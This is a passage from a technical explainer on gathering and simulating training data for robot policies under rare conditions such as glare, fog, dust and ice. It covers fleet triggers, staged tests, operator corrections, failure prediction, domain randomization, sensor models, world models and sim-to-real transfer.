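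Even a good trigger saves mostly irrelevant clips when the condition is rare. Suppose low sun and a dust cloud coincide in one drive out of 10,000, and the trigger saves a clip from 90% of these drives and 1% of all others. In 100,000 drives, it would save nine useful clips and about 1,000 useless ones. A person would still have to check all these clips, but that is far less work than checking 100,000 drives.

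Triggers also can't make a condition occur more often. At 250 drives a day, the owner would meet this combination about once every 40 days and would need more than three years to collect 30 episodes. Forty similar yards that pooled their data could collect them in a month. The fleet should also save a small random sample of drives, because triggered clips over-represent rare conditions and the owner can't use them alone to estimate how often each condition occurs.

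The main advantage of a fleet is that it encounters conditions nobody thought to list. Burro makes self-driving carts for farms and plant nurseries. Sood (2026), in *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This*, reviews eight years of the company's deployment data and names sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments among the conditions that no simulation had predicted. A greenhouse can change a lot within a season as plants grow and staff move the benches. On its website, Burro advertises more than 100 years of autonomous driving, growing by three to five years every month. This is a marketing figure, and the total isn't broken down by condition.

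Some roboticists doubt that most fleets will produce such valuable data. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a post on the blog itcanthink, argues that most deployments need large specialist support teams and can't grow easily, and that their data are worth less than people assume. It makes an exception for self-driving, where a single task is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost endlessly. The objection is strongest for a robot that repeats one task in one building, because another ordinary day adds very little, although a trigger could still make an unusual day useful.

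### Staging the condition

The owner can stage a condition instead of waiting for it to occur. A fog or dust chamber fills an enclosed space with droplets or particles, a shaker table vibrates mounted equipment at a chosen frequency, and a bright lamp near the ground can imitate low sun. An engineer can set and measure the strength of the condition. They can also repeat the same run with and without it, which makes staging the only one of the four methods that yields matched pairs of recordings.

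Researchers have often used staged tests to measure sensors without training a policy. Examples include the tests in which clouds of flour and cement were released in front of a lidar, and those in which a lidar was shaken on a moving platform. In a dissertation from the University of Coimbra, Gaspar tested how mounting position, temperature, dust, vibration, ambient light and rain affected a field robot's sensors, and produced guidelines for installing sensors.

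Staged data may differ from the real condition in the respect that matters. A lamp that dazzles a person may saturate far fewer pixels than the sun does, so the engineer should compare the staged images with at least a few real ones. Staging can also teach the model a shortcut. If every foggy image in the dataset comes from the same chamber, the model may learn to associate the chamber's walls with fog. Recording the chamber in clear air as well, and testing the model outdoors, would reveal this.

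### Learning from human corrections

An operator supervising a robot can take over when it starts to go wrong, and the recording of that correction is then added to the training set. Corrections cover situations that ordinary demonstrations omit, such as the yard robot drifting off its usual line, because they start wherever the policy has taken the robot.

As a policy improves, it needs fewer corrections, and the operator spends more time watching it succeed. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports on one policy that succeeded in 86% of runs, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. The policy failed in about 53% of runs from that quarter and in less than 1% of the others. Fifty runs from random positions would include about seven failures, while fifty from the difficult quarter would include about 27.

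After each round of training, Mulligan has the policy attempt the task 50 times without help. In the next round, supervised runs start at the exact positions where the policy failed, up to a limit, and the remaining runs start as far as possible from every position already tried. This divides the operator's time between known failures and the search for new ones.

Ankile and colleagues also found a weakness in the corrections. If a robot drops an object, the correction shows it how to pick the object up again, but not how to avoid dropping it. In such cases the operator returns everything to the starting position and demonstrates the whole task. When a real arm had to insert a marker into a holder, its success rate after one round was 38% with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. After two rounds the rates were nearly equal, at 47% with them and 48% without.

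On three real tasks, the complete method beat ordinary corrections from random starting positions by 10, 16 and 34 percentage points. Part of this gain came from a better learning algorithm, which also uses failed runs to judge which actions are promising. Targeted starting positions still did better in simulation, where the team changed nothing else. All these experiments varied the positions of objects, but not the light, the air or the state of the robot. Failures probably cluster by those conditions too, but an owner would have to check.

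Training data for the yard needs to show prevention as well as recovery. If an operator presses the stop button as the robot approaches someone in low sun, the correction shows only an emergency stop at close range. The robot also needs a full demonstration in which the operator slows it well before it reaches the person.

Glare and dust are a further problem for remote operators, who see the yard through the robot's camera. If glare saturates the pixels around a pedestrian, the operator can't see the pedestrian either. Someone has to stand in the yard, or the remote operator needs another camera.

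Corrections also vary in quality. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions in robot-arm tasks and found that they are often not the best available action and can diverge from what the policy is learning to do. Its training method therefore tries to use the corrections without letting poor ones limit the final policy.

One person can't watch many robots closely. *Value as Memory* (2026) lists several systems, including Fleet-DAgger, Sirius-Fleet and ARMADA, that assign operators across a fleet or call in an operator only when necessary. These systems work only if they can detect when a robot needs help. For example, a robot that classifies a person in glare as open tarmac with high confidence might never alert an operator.

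A large fleet can also learn from its own successes. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared one policy, which people had first trained with demonstrations and corrections. When a robot failed, the software took about three seconds of its recording from just before the end. It then searched all the fleet's successful runs for similar moments and trained the policy more often on the actions the successful robots had taken. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate for packaging a phone from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials each, on robots that had supplied no training data.

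People no longer had to demonstrate or correct actions at this stage, but they still labelled each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. The method also needs some successful runs to copy, so it suits conditions that robots handle unreliably more than those in which they always fail. If every robot in the fleet fails in low sun, for example, there is no successful low-sun run to retrieve.

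Labelling a run only as a success or failure can also leave out what an owner most needs to know. For example, a delivery counts as a success even if the robot stopped 20 centimetres from someone's leg. Ye and colleagues report that robot datasets often discard near-failures or label them only coarsely, and they recommend systematically preserving failures in future data collection.

### Predicting which conditions to record

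These methods take less work if the owner knows in advance which conditions the policy will fail in. Testing each condition on the robot is slow, so *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboART, which predicts failures from edited photographs.

The researchers tested it on a robot arm that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and the same pink table background. They trained two policies with different designs, and each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials in ordinary conditions. For each new condition, RoboART makes a prediction in four steps:

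1. An image-editing model changes ordinary photographs from the start of each run to show the new condition, such as blue light or a person beside the table. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects all four.
2. The policy converts each edited image into an embedding. RoboART calculates the cosine distance between this embedding and those of the most similar ordinary images, and averages the distances.
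3. An image counts as anomalous if its average distance is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, here about 35%.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 − α, where α is the share of edited images that are anomalous. If 80 out of 100 images with blue light are above the threshold, the prediction is 20%.

The method uses the policy's own embeddings, so it measures how unusual an image is to that policy, which can differ greatly from how unusual it looks to a person. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would do far more harm.

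Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on the real robot. The trials covered twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height. The predicted and measured rankings agreed well for both policies, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 would be perfect agreement). The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

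Some of that error comes from the measurements, which used only about 20 trials per condition. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, chance alone makes a 20-trial estimate wrong by about 9 points on average. That could account for most of the error with the first policy but only about half of it with the second. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

The team then collected data in the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a blue table and the changed table height. It recorded about 100 demonstrations in each condition, which took about an hour per condition. It then continued training the policy on a mixture of 20% new data and 80% old data, which gave each new demonstration roughly two and a half times the weight of an old one.

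Success rose to two to seven times its previous level in those three conditions. It also rose to two to five times under the other colours of light and table, for which the team had collected no data, and it improved in ordinary conditions too. This is some of the most direct evidence that targeted collection works on a real robot, and that a policy does not need recordings of every variation. However, the conditions were closely related. Training on blue light helped with red and green light, which differ from blue light much less than a sun that saturates the camera does.

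The multiples are also hard to interpret. A sevenfold rise is possible only from a starting rate of 14% or less, which in 20 trials means two or three successes. The researchers also compared the new policy with the old one, not with a policy given 300 extra demonstrations in ordinary conditions. The improvement in ordinary conditions suggests that extra data and training contributed something, though they probably can't explain all of a large gain.

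RoboART has limitations that matter outdoors. It can't detect conditions that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object, a worn joint or a weak battery. Its lighting edits leave shadows unchanged, and an added object may look different from two cameras in physically impossible ways. The method also uses only the first image of each run, so it would miss glare that begins when the yard robot turns a corner. An edited low sun might also be misleading if the editing model paints a bright sky but leaves the person in front of it clearly visible.

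When photographs aren't enough, choosing trials carefully can reduce the number of real tests needed. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to predict the policy's score for every untested combination of conditions, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. They then ran whichever trial was expected to be most informative. In 2,331 real trials that varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint, this approach typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of a budget of 100, compared with random testing. It suits conditions that an engineer can change in minutes, but not conditions such as fog and low sun, which can't be switched on demand.

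### Dividing a budget between conditions

Collecting data wherever the policy does worst can waste a recording budget, because data from another condition may help more. If dense dust hides everything from the camera, a thousand recordings in dust will hardly improve a policy that relies on the camera, while fifty recordings in low sun might help a lot.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the benefit of more data before collecting it. They take an existing dataset, remove the demonstrations that vary one factor, such as lighting, and then put them back in stages. At each stage they train a policy and measure its overall success. About four points are often enough to fit a curve:

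predicted success = 1 − a(n + m)^b

Here n is the number of demonstrations that vary this factor, and m is the number of all other demonstrations. The constants a and b are fitted, with b negative so that the gains shrink as data accumulate. The planned budget goes to the factor, or pair of factors, whose curve rises most over the next K demonstrations.

The team compared this rule with three others on five simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the average success rate after they collected 20 or 100 more demonstrations.

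| How the budget was divided | 20 more | 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| All to the steepest curve | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| All to the factor with the lowest success | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equally between factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| By worst-group weighting (Re-Mix) | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The advantage varied a lot between tasks. With 100 more demonstrations, the steepest-curve rule beat the lowest-success rule by 17 points on one peg-insertion task but by only 0.4 points on one of the tool-use tasks. On real robots, Zha and colleagues report gains of up to 26 percentage points over the other rules. Each policy was tested in only about 15 real-robot trials, so even a 26-point difference between two policies could be due to chance.

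Drawing the curves also takes a lot of training and testing. Five factors grouped into pairs required 12 trained policies, and each combination of policy and factor needs roughly 10 to 20 trials on a real robot. A variant replaces those trials with the similarity between the policy's embeddings of training and test images, much as RoboART does. It usually did about as well as the full method, but on one simulated task with 100 more demonstrations it reached 73.4%, compared with 83.4% for the full method and 78.5% for an equal split.

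The curves measure overall success, which is the more serious limitation for safety. A critical cell that occurs in one drive out of 10,000 barely affects the overall rate, so this rule would assign it almost no data collection. The owner should first bring every critical cell up to its minimum and use the curves only to divide the remaining collection effort, or draw the curves from tests in critical cells alone. Each demonstration in the study also varied only one factor, so the method fills rows of the owner's table but doesn't cover combinations of factors.

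Another approach estimates the value of individual recordings. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were removed or given more weight. *CUPID* (2025) uses this to rank demonstrations by their effect on a policy's expected return, in order to remove harmful ones and choose the most useful from a new batch. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) warns that applying influence functions to robot data in a simple way gives noisy scores and tends to select near-duplicates that cover few situations. It reduces the noise by scoring each example on the one validation example it influences most, instead of averaging over all validation examples. Either method could help the owner decide which of 500 triggered clips to label first, but neither can estimate the value of a condition that nobody has recorded.

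### What collection costs

The hour that Majumdar and colleagues needed for 100 demonstrations is close to the shortest realistic time. A motion planner collected their original training data automatically, the robot stood indoors, and they only had to change a lamp or the table to change the condition. *Physical AI* gives an even faster example, in which seven arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours, or over 700 an hour for each arm. It also advises including the resetting and supervision that robots still require in the cost of automatic collection.

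Outdoor recording is much slower. Suppose the yard robot's owner has ten critical cells to fill and wants 30 episodes in each, with no more than five from any one day so that they differ enough. That means 60 sessions. If each session takes two people half a day, recording takes 60 person-days, not counting days when they need low sun but the sky stays overcast.

Recordings can also become outdated. Reis and colleagues point out that data lose relevance as new kinds of vehicle appear, and that existing data may not suit a system with different sensors or calibration. Giving the yard robot a camera with a wider brightness range could make its low-sun recordings partly obsolete, but could also reduce the need for them. Reis and colleagues also compare data sources, based on their judgement rather than measurements. They rate real driving data as poor on cost, reproducibility and control, but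 good on accuracy. They rate its coverage of rare events as limited, and that of simulation and generative models as poor.

### Conditions too dangerous or too rare to record

Some scenes are dangerous only because the robot is moving. The owner can collect images of people against low sun by parking the robot with its wheels locked and asking people to walk in front of it at different distances. These images are enough for a perception model but not for a vision-language-action model, which might learn to stop whenever the sun is low because standing still is the only action in the recordings. The owner would also need drives in which an operator approaches a dummy and brakes early, and others in which the robot continues safely through low sun with nobody ahead.

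Parked robots and dummies can't cover every condition. A dummy doesn't stumble, change its mind or jump backwards, and a real person can't take its place. Some faults, such as brakes failing on a wet slope near a loading door, are also hard to stage safely.

Other conditions are harmless to record but almost never occur. At 250 drives a day, the owner would expect a combination that occurs in one drive in a million about once every 11 years. A trigger might catch it, but a single recording is hardly enough for training and far too little for testing. If an engineer can describe the combination, a simulator may be able to produce it.

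## Producing rare conditions in simulation

A simulator computes how a robot and its surroundings would move and what the robot's sensors would record. The engineer chooses the conditions and how often each one occurs. A combination of conditions that occurs in one in a million real drives can occur in one in ten simulated drives, which is often enough to affect training. The simulated condition still has to affect the robot as the real one would, and whether it does depends on how the simulator produces it.

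### One episode in a physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates motion, contact and light from equations. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's robot simulator with eight others and reports that only NVIDIA's has strong built-in support for both ray tracing, which follows the paths of light rays, and rendering many scenes in parallel. One of the paper's four authors works for NVIDIA.

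Engineers train policies in Isaac Sim through a framework called Isaac Lab, whose workings *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes. For the yard robot, they would first supply 3D models of the yard, the robot and the people in it. One episode would then run as follows:

1. The program resets the scene and draws values for this episode, such as a ground friction of 0.35, an 18 kg parcel, a command delay of 15 milliseconds and a sun 8 degrees above the horizon.
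2. The policy receives the simulated camera image and other readings, and outputs a target speed and a turning rate.
3. An actuator model converts these into forces at the wheels. It can hold each command back for a few steps to imitate the delay, or reduce the available torque at high speed.
4. The physics engine advances the scene, perhaps in four steps of 5 milliseconds, and works out every movement and contact.
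5. The program calculates the reward and checks whether the robot has arrived or hit something.
6. The renderer and sensor models produce the next readings, with noise and drift if the engineer has added them, and the cycle returns to step 2.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a four-legged robot in 4,096 simultaneous simulations on one graphics card. The friction under its feet varied from 0.4 to 1.1, and a random push changed its speed every 10 to 15 seconds. For a two-legged wheeled robot, *CTBC* (2025) varied friction from 0.2 to 1.6, delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds, and payload from 0.5 kg below normal to 2 kg above.

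This approach suits any condition an engineer can express as a number in the simulator's equations. An engineer can model a wet floor as lower friction, a weak battery roughly as a lower torque limit, and a loose mount as a camera turned by two degrees. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that Isaac Lab 3.0, released in November 2026, can now also model cables and cloth through a second physics engine, Newton.

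Dust and vibration are harder to simulate. Isaac Lab's fast lidar model finds where each ray meets a solid surface. A dust cloud has no surface, so the ray passes through it unless someone adds a model of dust. The lidar model also calculates all the rays of a scan for the same instant, so training with it would not include the distorted scans that a shaking lidar produces.

### Domain randomization

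Nobody knows the exact friction of the yard on a given morning. Domain randomization deals with this by varying the simulator's appearance and physics at random, so that reality resembles one more variation. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the variations:

max over θ of E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ξ for one complete set of simulator values, and p for the distribution the engineer chose. J is the expected return of the policy π_θ in the simulated world ξ.

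Others had already varied simulated scenes or physics, but the best-known early demonstration is by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table, using only crude simulated images. They randomised the lights, camera angle and extra objects in each image, and gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern. The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. The patterns looked nothing like real materials, but they varied so much that the network had to rely on shape instead.

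That approach works when the sensor data still contains the information the robot needs after the change. A saturated patch of sky contains no outline of a person for the network to learn, so randomizing glare could at best teach the yard robot to slow down when it can't see, and only if the reward penalizes driving on.

The choice of range also involves a trade-off. Suppose the policy can't measure the friction under its wheels and must always be able to stop within half a metre.

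| Lowest friction in training | Highest speed that meets the rule | Stopping distance on ice with friction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 0.1 | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 0.02 | 0.44 m/s | 0.1 m |

A robot trained on the narrow range overshoots by a metre and a half on its first icy morning, while one trained on the widest range moves slowly all summer to allow for a surface that may not exist in the yard. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem and recommends first measuring what can be measured, then randomizing over the remaining uncertainty.

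A small simulated experiment in *GzDRL* (2026) shows this trade-off. Two policies learned to balance an inverted pendulum on a quadrotor drone, one with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% and the other with fixed values. The policy trained with variation had a lower average reward during training (398 against 428) but scored higher in 1,000 test episodes with varied values (643 against 440). The difference in training was small compared with the spread between episodes, so it is less well established than the difference in testing. The test varied the same properties as the training, so it does not show how either policy would handle a different kind of fault.

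Simulated episodes can rarely match real conditions even when the range for each property includes its real value. If six properties vary independently, and the real value of each lies in a band covering a fifth of its range, only about one episode in 16,000 falls within all six bands. Properties can also depend on one another. An object at rest needs at least as much force to start sliding as to keep sliding, so *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) draws the sliding friction first and then a static friction that is no lower. Similarly, a simulation of the yard should not combine ice with July sunlight.

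The properties worth varying depend on the robot. For a small two-legged robot, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) found joint friction and actuator delay essential, and the real robot collapsed immediately without an accurate model of joint friction. The bicycle project found no clear benefit from varying how strongly the motors respond.

An adaptive policy can avoid some of the caution because it estimates the current condition from its recent readings. The yard robot, for example, could detect wheel slip and slow down only on ice. *Physical AI* points out that training such a policy requires both fixed conditions and ones that change during an episode, such as a sudden slip. Another technique, automatic domain randomization, starts with narrow ranges and widens each one once the policy performs well across it.

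### Fitting the simulator to recorded motion

Calibration narrows the uncertainty that randomization would otherwise have to cover. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, give a procedure for legged robots:

1. They fix the robot's body in the air so that its legs swing freely, and move all the joints back and forth for 20 to 60 seconds, starting slowly and speeding up.
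2. They send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies, each with different values for the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of every joint, plus one overall delay. A robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 unknowns.
3. They score each copy by its average squared error, (1/k) Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖², where q lists the joint positions at one moment and k is the number of moments.
4. An evolutionary search proposes new values close to those of the best copies, and the process repeats until the simulated motion matches the recording.

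After this fit, Bjelonic and colleagues trained walking policies without randomizing the robot's own dynamics. They still varied the ground friction, the terrain and random pushes. Calibration could not have supplied those values, because a robot hanging in the air provides no data about the ground.

The same limitation applies to rare states of the robot. A fit made in May describes the yard robot as it was then, with a charged battery and tight screws. To simulate a worn joint, the owner would have to repeat the measurement on a worn robot, or guess how far the values drift and randomize over that range. The recorded motion must also depend on the property being measured. As *Physical AI* notes, grasps that never slip provide little information about sliding friction.

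Some errors remain whatever values the engineer chooses, because the simulator's equations omit the effect that causes them. A learned correction can sometimes compensate. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* describes a project that recorded joint movements on the real robot and trained a small network to predict the torque from the joints' recent positions and speeds. The team had serious trouble transferring policies to the robot before it added this network to the simulator. A related method, ASAP, trains a network to adjust each simulated action so that the simulated robot moves like the recorded one.

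A learned correction can fit the recordings for the wrong reason. If the yard robot's wheel sensor reads 3% low, for example, the network may learn to imitate weaker motors. *Physical AI* recommends testing the corrected simulator at speeds, loads and contact points that the fitting data did not include. A rare condition usually lies outside the fitting data, so a good match on ordinary drives is weak evidence that the correction will be accurate on ice.

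### Sensor models for fog, dust and glare

A sensor model calculates how a condition changes the readings. For lidar in fog, it needs two equations. The first gives the strength of the echo from a solid object at distance R, and the second gives the echo from the fog itself at distance r:

P_object = K · (ρ/π) · e^(−2αR) / R²

P_fog = K · β · (cτ/2) · e^(−2αr) / r²

K combines the laser's power and the lidar's optics, and ρ is the share of light that the object reflects. The attenuation α is the rate per metre at which fog removes light from the beam, and the factor 2 appears because the light travels out and back. The backscatter β measures how much light the fog returns towards the sensor. The speed of light is c and the duration of the pulse is τ, so cτ/2 is the depth of fog that contributes to the echo at any instant.

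Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength, which gives α ≈ 3/V. In dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres, α is about 0.06 per metre. For a person 20 metres from the yard robot, e^(−2 × 0.06 × 20) is 0.09, so the echo has 9% of its strength in clear air and is as faint as the echo from a person 66 metres away on a clear day.

The fog's echo can be stronger than the person's. For water droplets, β is roughly α/20, or 0.003 here. With a 5-nanosecond pulse and dark clothing that reflects 10% of the light, the echo from fog 5 metres away is about seven times as strong as the person's. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo would report an obstacle at 5 metres and miss the person. Real lidars often pick up less from nearby fog than this formula predicts, because the laser beam and the detector's field of view do not fully overlap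 at close range.

Desert dust typically returns less light than fog for the same attenuation, with β nearer α/50. The dust cloud from a passing lorry also varies in density, so the model has to add up the attenuation along each ray instead of using a single α. For cement dust, the engineer needs to set the model's values from measurements like those in the tests with flour and cement, because changing the colour of simulated fog isn't enough.

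For a camera, fog fades each object and adds a veil of scattered light:

I = J · e^(−αd) + A · (1 − e^(−αd))

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance. At 20 metres with α = 0.06, only 30% of the original contrast remains. Ray-traced scenes can also include fire. Gao and colleagues cite a dataset of simulated indoor fires in a range of rooms and difficult lighting.

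To simulate glare, the renderer must calculate the scene's true brightness without an upper limit, then spread some of the light across the image as a lens would, then apply the exposure, and only then cut off values above 255. Suppose a person in a coat with a brightness of 1 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 3, near a sky with a brightness of 50,000. If the lens scatters one ten-thousandth of the sky's light onto both the coat and the wall, each gains 5 units. The wall was three times as bright as the coat and is now only a third brighter, so the person is harder to see. Painting a white disc on a finished photograph leaves the coat and wall unchanged, so a policy could pass every test made this way and still miss a person in real glare. A glare model fitted to a clean lens would underestimate the glare from a dirty one.

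### Reconstructions of real scenes

Reconstructing a real place in simulation saves engineers from building every trailer and kerb by hand. World Labs, a company that develops models of 3D scenes, describes such a system in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The system records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and turns them into an interactive simulation. One way to check the simulation is to run the same sequence of actions in it and on the real robot, then compare the images, the movement of objects and the outcome. The system then varies the appearance, clutter, physics, camera position and robot state to produce thousands of versions of one real task.

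World Labs says that policies trained this way need no real-world training data. But the reconstruction uses real recordings, so the yard robot's owner would still have to record the yard, but could skip recording it again in every condition.

The main difficulty is changing what the recording has fixed. Many reconstructions use Gaussian splats, which are millions of small coloured blobs that together reproduce the original photographs. Their colours usually include the light at the time of recording. If the owner records the yard at noon and then moves the simulated sun to the horizon, the short noon shadows may remain. The method also works poorly far from the original camera positions. Waymo (2026) reports in *The Waymo World Model* that such scenes break down visually when a simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. More input images help, and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) can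 reconstruct a scene from one image or up to several dozen. The model still has to guess what no image shows, such as the view behind a trailer.

A simulated scene may also look right but lack working parts, such as the hinge on a gate. *Physical AI* cites a benchmark, Video2World, in which AI agents rebuild a simulated task from a video. The best of nine agent systems succeeded in 25.5% of cases, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. GPT-6 Astra recovered the shapes of objects more accurately than any other agent but succeeded in only 10.7% of cases.

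### World models and edited video

A world model is a generative model that predicts what a robot's sensors would record next, given the robot's actions. It has learned from video what rain and snow look like, so it doesn't need equations for them.

Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's own movements, to find out what would have happened if it had not given way, or rearrange the road and the other traffic. They can also describe in words a change such as fog, snow or a different time of day. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the readings that Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the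 road.

Newer general models offer similar control. In October, *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which lets a user change the weather by typing. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) gives a dust storm and a flooding room as examples of typed commands. Such a command doesn't set the density of the dust the way α does, so an engineer who needs to know at what density the robot fails would have to estimate it from the generated images.

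Video editing is a more limited use of the same technology. *Physical AI* describes how NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer takes outlines, distances and object labels from a physics simulator and generates realistic video that matches them. The simulator still sets the position of everything in the scene, and the model changes only the appearance. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun et al., 2026) describes similar tools that restyle recordings from real robots or change the camera's viewpoint.

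Edited video creates two risks for training. First, the edit may move something that the labels depend on. If the model shifts a person by half a metre while adding smoke, the label marks the wrong place. *Physical AI* advises checking for this around contacts, thin structures and partly hidden objects. Second, an edit leaves the recorded actions unchanged. If an operator drove across the yard at 2 metres a second on a clear day and the owner edits the recording to show dense fog, imitation learning would teach the policy to cross dense fog at that speed. The edited images can still train a perception model, but a policy needs new actions, for example from an operator driving in the simulation.

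### Tracing a gap to its source

When a policy does well in simulation but badly in the yard, the fix depends on which part of the simulation is wrong. *Physical AI* distinguishes four sources of this gap, which the table applies to the yard robot.

| Source | Possible sign | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The real robot slides further than the simulated one | Send both the same commands and compare their movements | Calibration, a learned correction or randomized physics |
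| Observation | The robot brakes correctly but too late, or fails only in certain light | Compare sensor readings from matching scenes, and measure the delay from image to motor | Camera calibration, better models of noise and delay, or more varied appearance |
| Distribution | Failures cluster in weather or layouts that training lacked | Break the results down by condition | Record or generate more of those conditions |
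| Success criterion | The simulator counts a delivery with a near miss as a success | Compare the simulator's definition of success with real outcomes | Change the definition and the reward, and relabel the data |

*Physical AI* illustrates this diagnosis with a hypothetical case. Robots open drawers in office kitchens, and at one site they keep stalling after a grasp that looks correct. Engineers rebuild the kitchen in simulation, where the robot makes the same approach but opens the drawer easily. The grasp is therefore probably sound, and the simulated drawer is wrong. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacked, a problem that better pictures of the kitchen would not have solved. The engineers add both parts, fit their strength to the measurements and vary it around the fitted values.

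### The objection from unmodelled conditions

The drawer also illustrates the central objection to simulation. A physics simulator contains only the conditions that someone thought to model, and nobody had thought of the damper. Generative models have a related limitation, because they learn from data in which dangerous conditions are rare. *Physical AI* warns that a world model trained on demonstrations rarely encounters failures and so tends to predict that actions succeed. For a yard robot, such a model might show the pedestrian stepping aside every time, and a policy trained in it could learn that braking is unnecessary.

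The objection is weaker for conditions already on the owner's list, such as low sun with people in front of the robot. A simulator with an accurate lens model can produce those scenes, but not conditions nobody has noticed, such as steam from a drain.

Developers of world models also reply that a condition that is rare for one fleet can be common in video from around the world. Waymo argues that the broader knowledge from such video lets its model produce situations its cars have never recorded. This is plausible for the appearance of a tornado, which many people have filmed, but less convincing for lidar, because almost none of those people had a lidar sensor. The model has to infer the lidar readings from what it learned in ordinary driving, and nobody can check the inference without a measurement.

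Perhaps the best reply is that a model can combine things it has learned separately. One of Waymo's examples is a snow-covered tropical street lined with palm trees. The model needs no video of that scene if it has learned about palm trees and about snow. If the same works for a scene that combines low sun, wet ground and dark clothing, the owner needs far fewer recordings.

Recombination works best when the parts don't affect each other. Snow lies on a palm tree much as it does on other trees, but dust in front of a low sun scatters light towards the camera and can make the whole cloud glow. A model that had learned dust at noon and low sun in clear air might add a brown haze to a bright sky and wrongly leave a person visible. A physics simulator that traces the scattered light would include the glow if its values for dust were right. The owner can test either method by recording the real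 combination a few times from a parked robot and comparing the pixels around a person with the simulated ones. A few recordings aren't enough for training but may be enough to reveal such an error.

Engineers can also add disturbances that correspond to no named condition. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that randomizing a simulator's physical values has the same effect as adding an extra torque at each joint. The simulator's equations limit which torques can arise this way, and may leave out, for example, the small jerks that a motor's magnets cause at certain positions. Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque, up to a fixed maximum, with a small neural network whose weights they draw at random for every episode. The torque depends on the robot's position and movement, so each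 episode has its own consistent but arbitrary fault. They report that a humanoid 180 centimetres tall coped better with unfamiliar conditions after this training than after ordinary randomization. The method covers a wider class of mechanical faults without anyone having to list them. It does not simulate camera problems, and an arbitrary disturbance to an image might not resemble glare.

The remaining conditions have to come from operation. In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some could fail to avoid standing water, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some could enter closed construction zones, as Vincent (2026) reports in a column for the Chinese site DoNews. Waymo had published its simulated flood in February. The recalls show that being able to generate a condition doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle it, though they don't prove that simulation failed, since Waymo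 may not have trained on such scenes. Vincent argues that familiar situations can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in new ways that cause failures, and that each real failure should become the starting point for further simulation. Engineers would first have to find the cause. If a car doesn't recognise a closure, more varied images of closures may help. If it recognises the closure but gives priority to avoiding something else, engineers have to change how training scores the two dangers, because extra images alone would do little.

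## How far training in simulation carries over to real robots

Engineers can tell whether training in simulation has worked only by testing the trained model on a real robot or on recordings from real sensors. Many of these tests cover only ordinary conditions, and a higher average success rate in those conditions is not evidence that the model handles low sun or dust any better. The most useful results on rare conditions are for fog, rain, night and coloured light, because researchers have tested these directly.

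### Walking

Walking is the best-known success. Figure's humanoid, for example, learned to walk in simulation. Lee's explanation comes from Brian Machado, chief executive of the robot company Bracket Bot, who points out that "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor stays put however the robot steps on it, so the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own mechanics accurately.

This explanation fits a flat, dry floor better than loose gravel, which shifts under each step. Lee doesn't report how many trials Figure's robot completed, or any results on rough ground or when the robot was pushed. The example therefore shows that walking learned in simulation can transfer in ordinary conditions, but not how often the robot would fall in rare ones.

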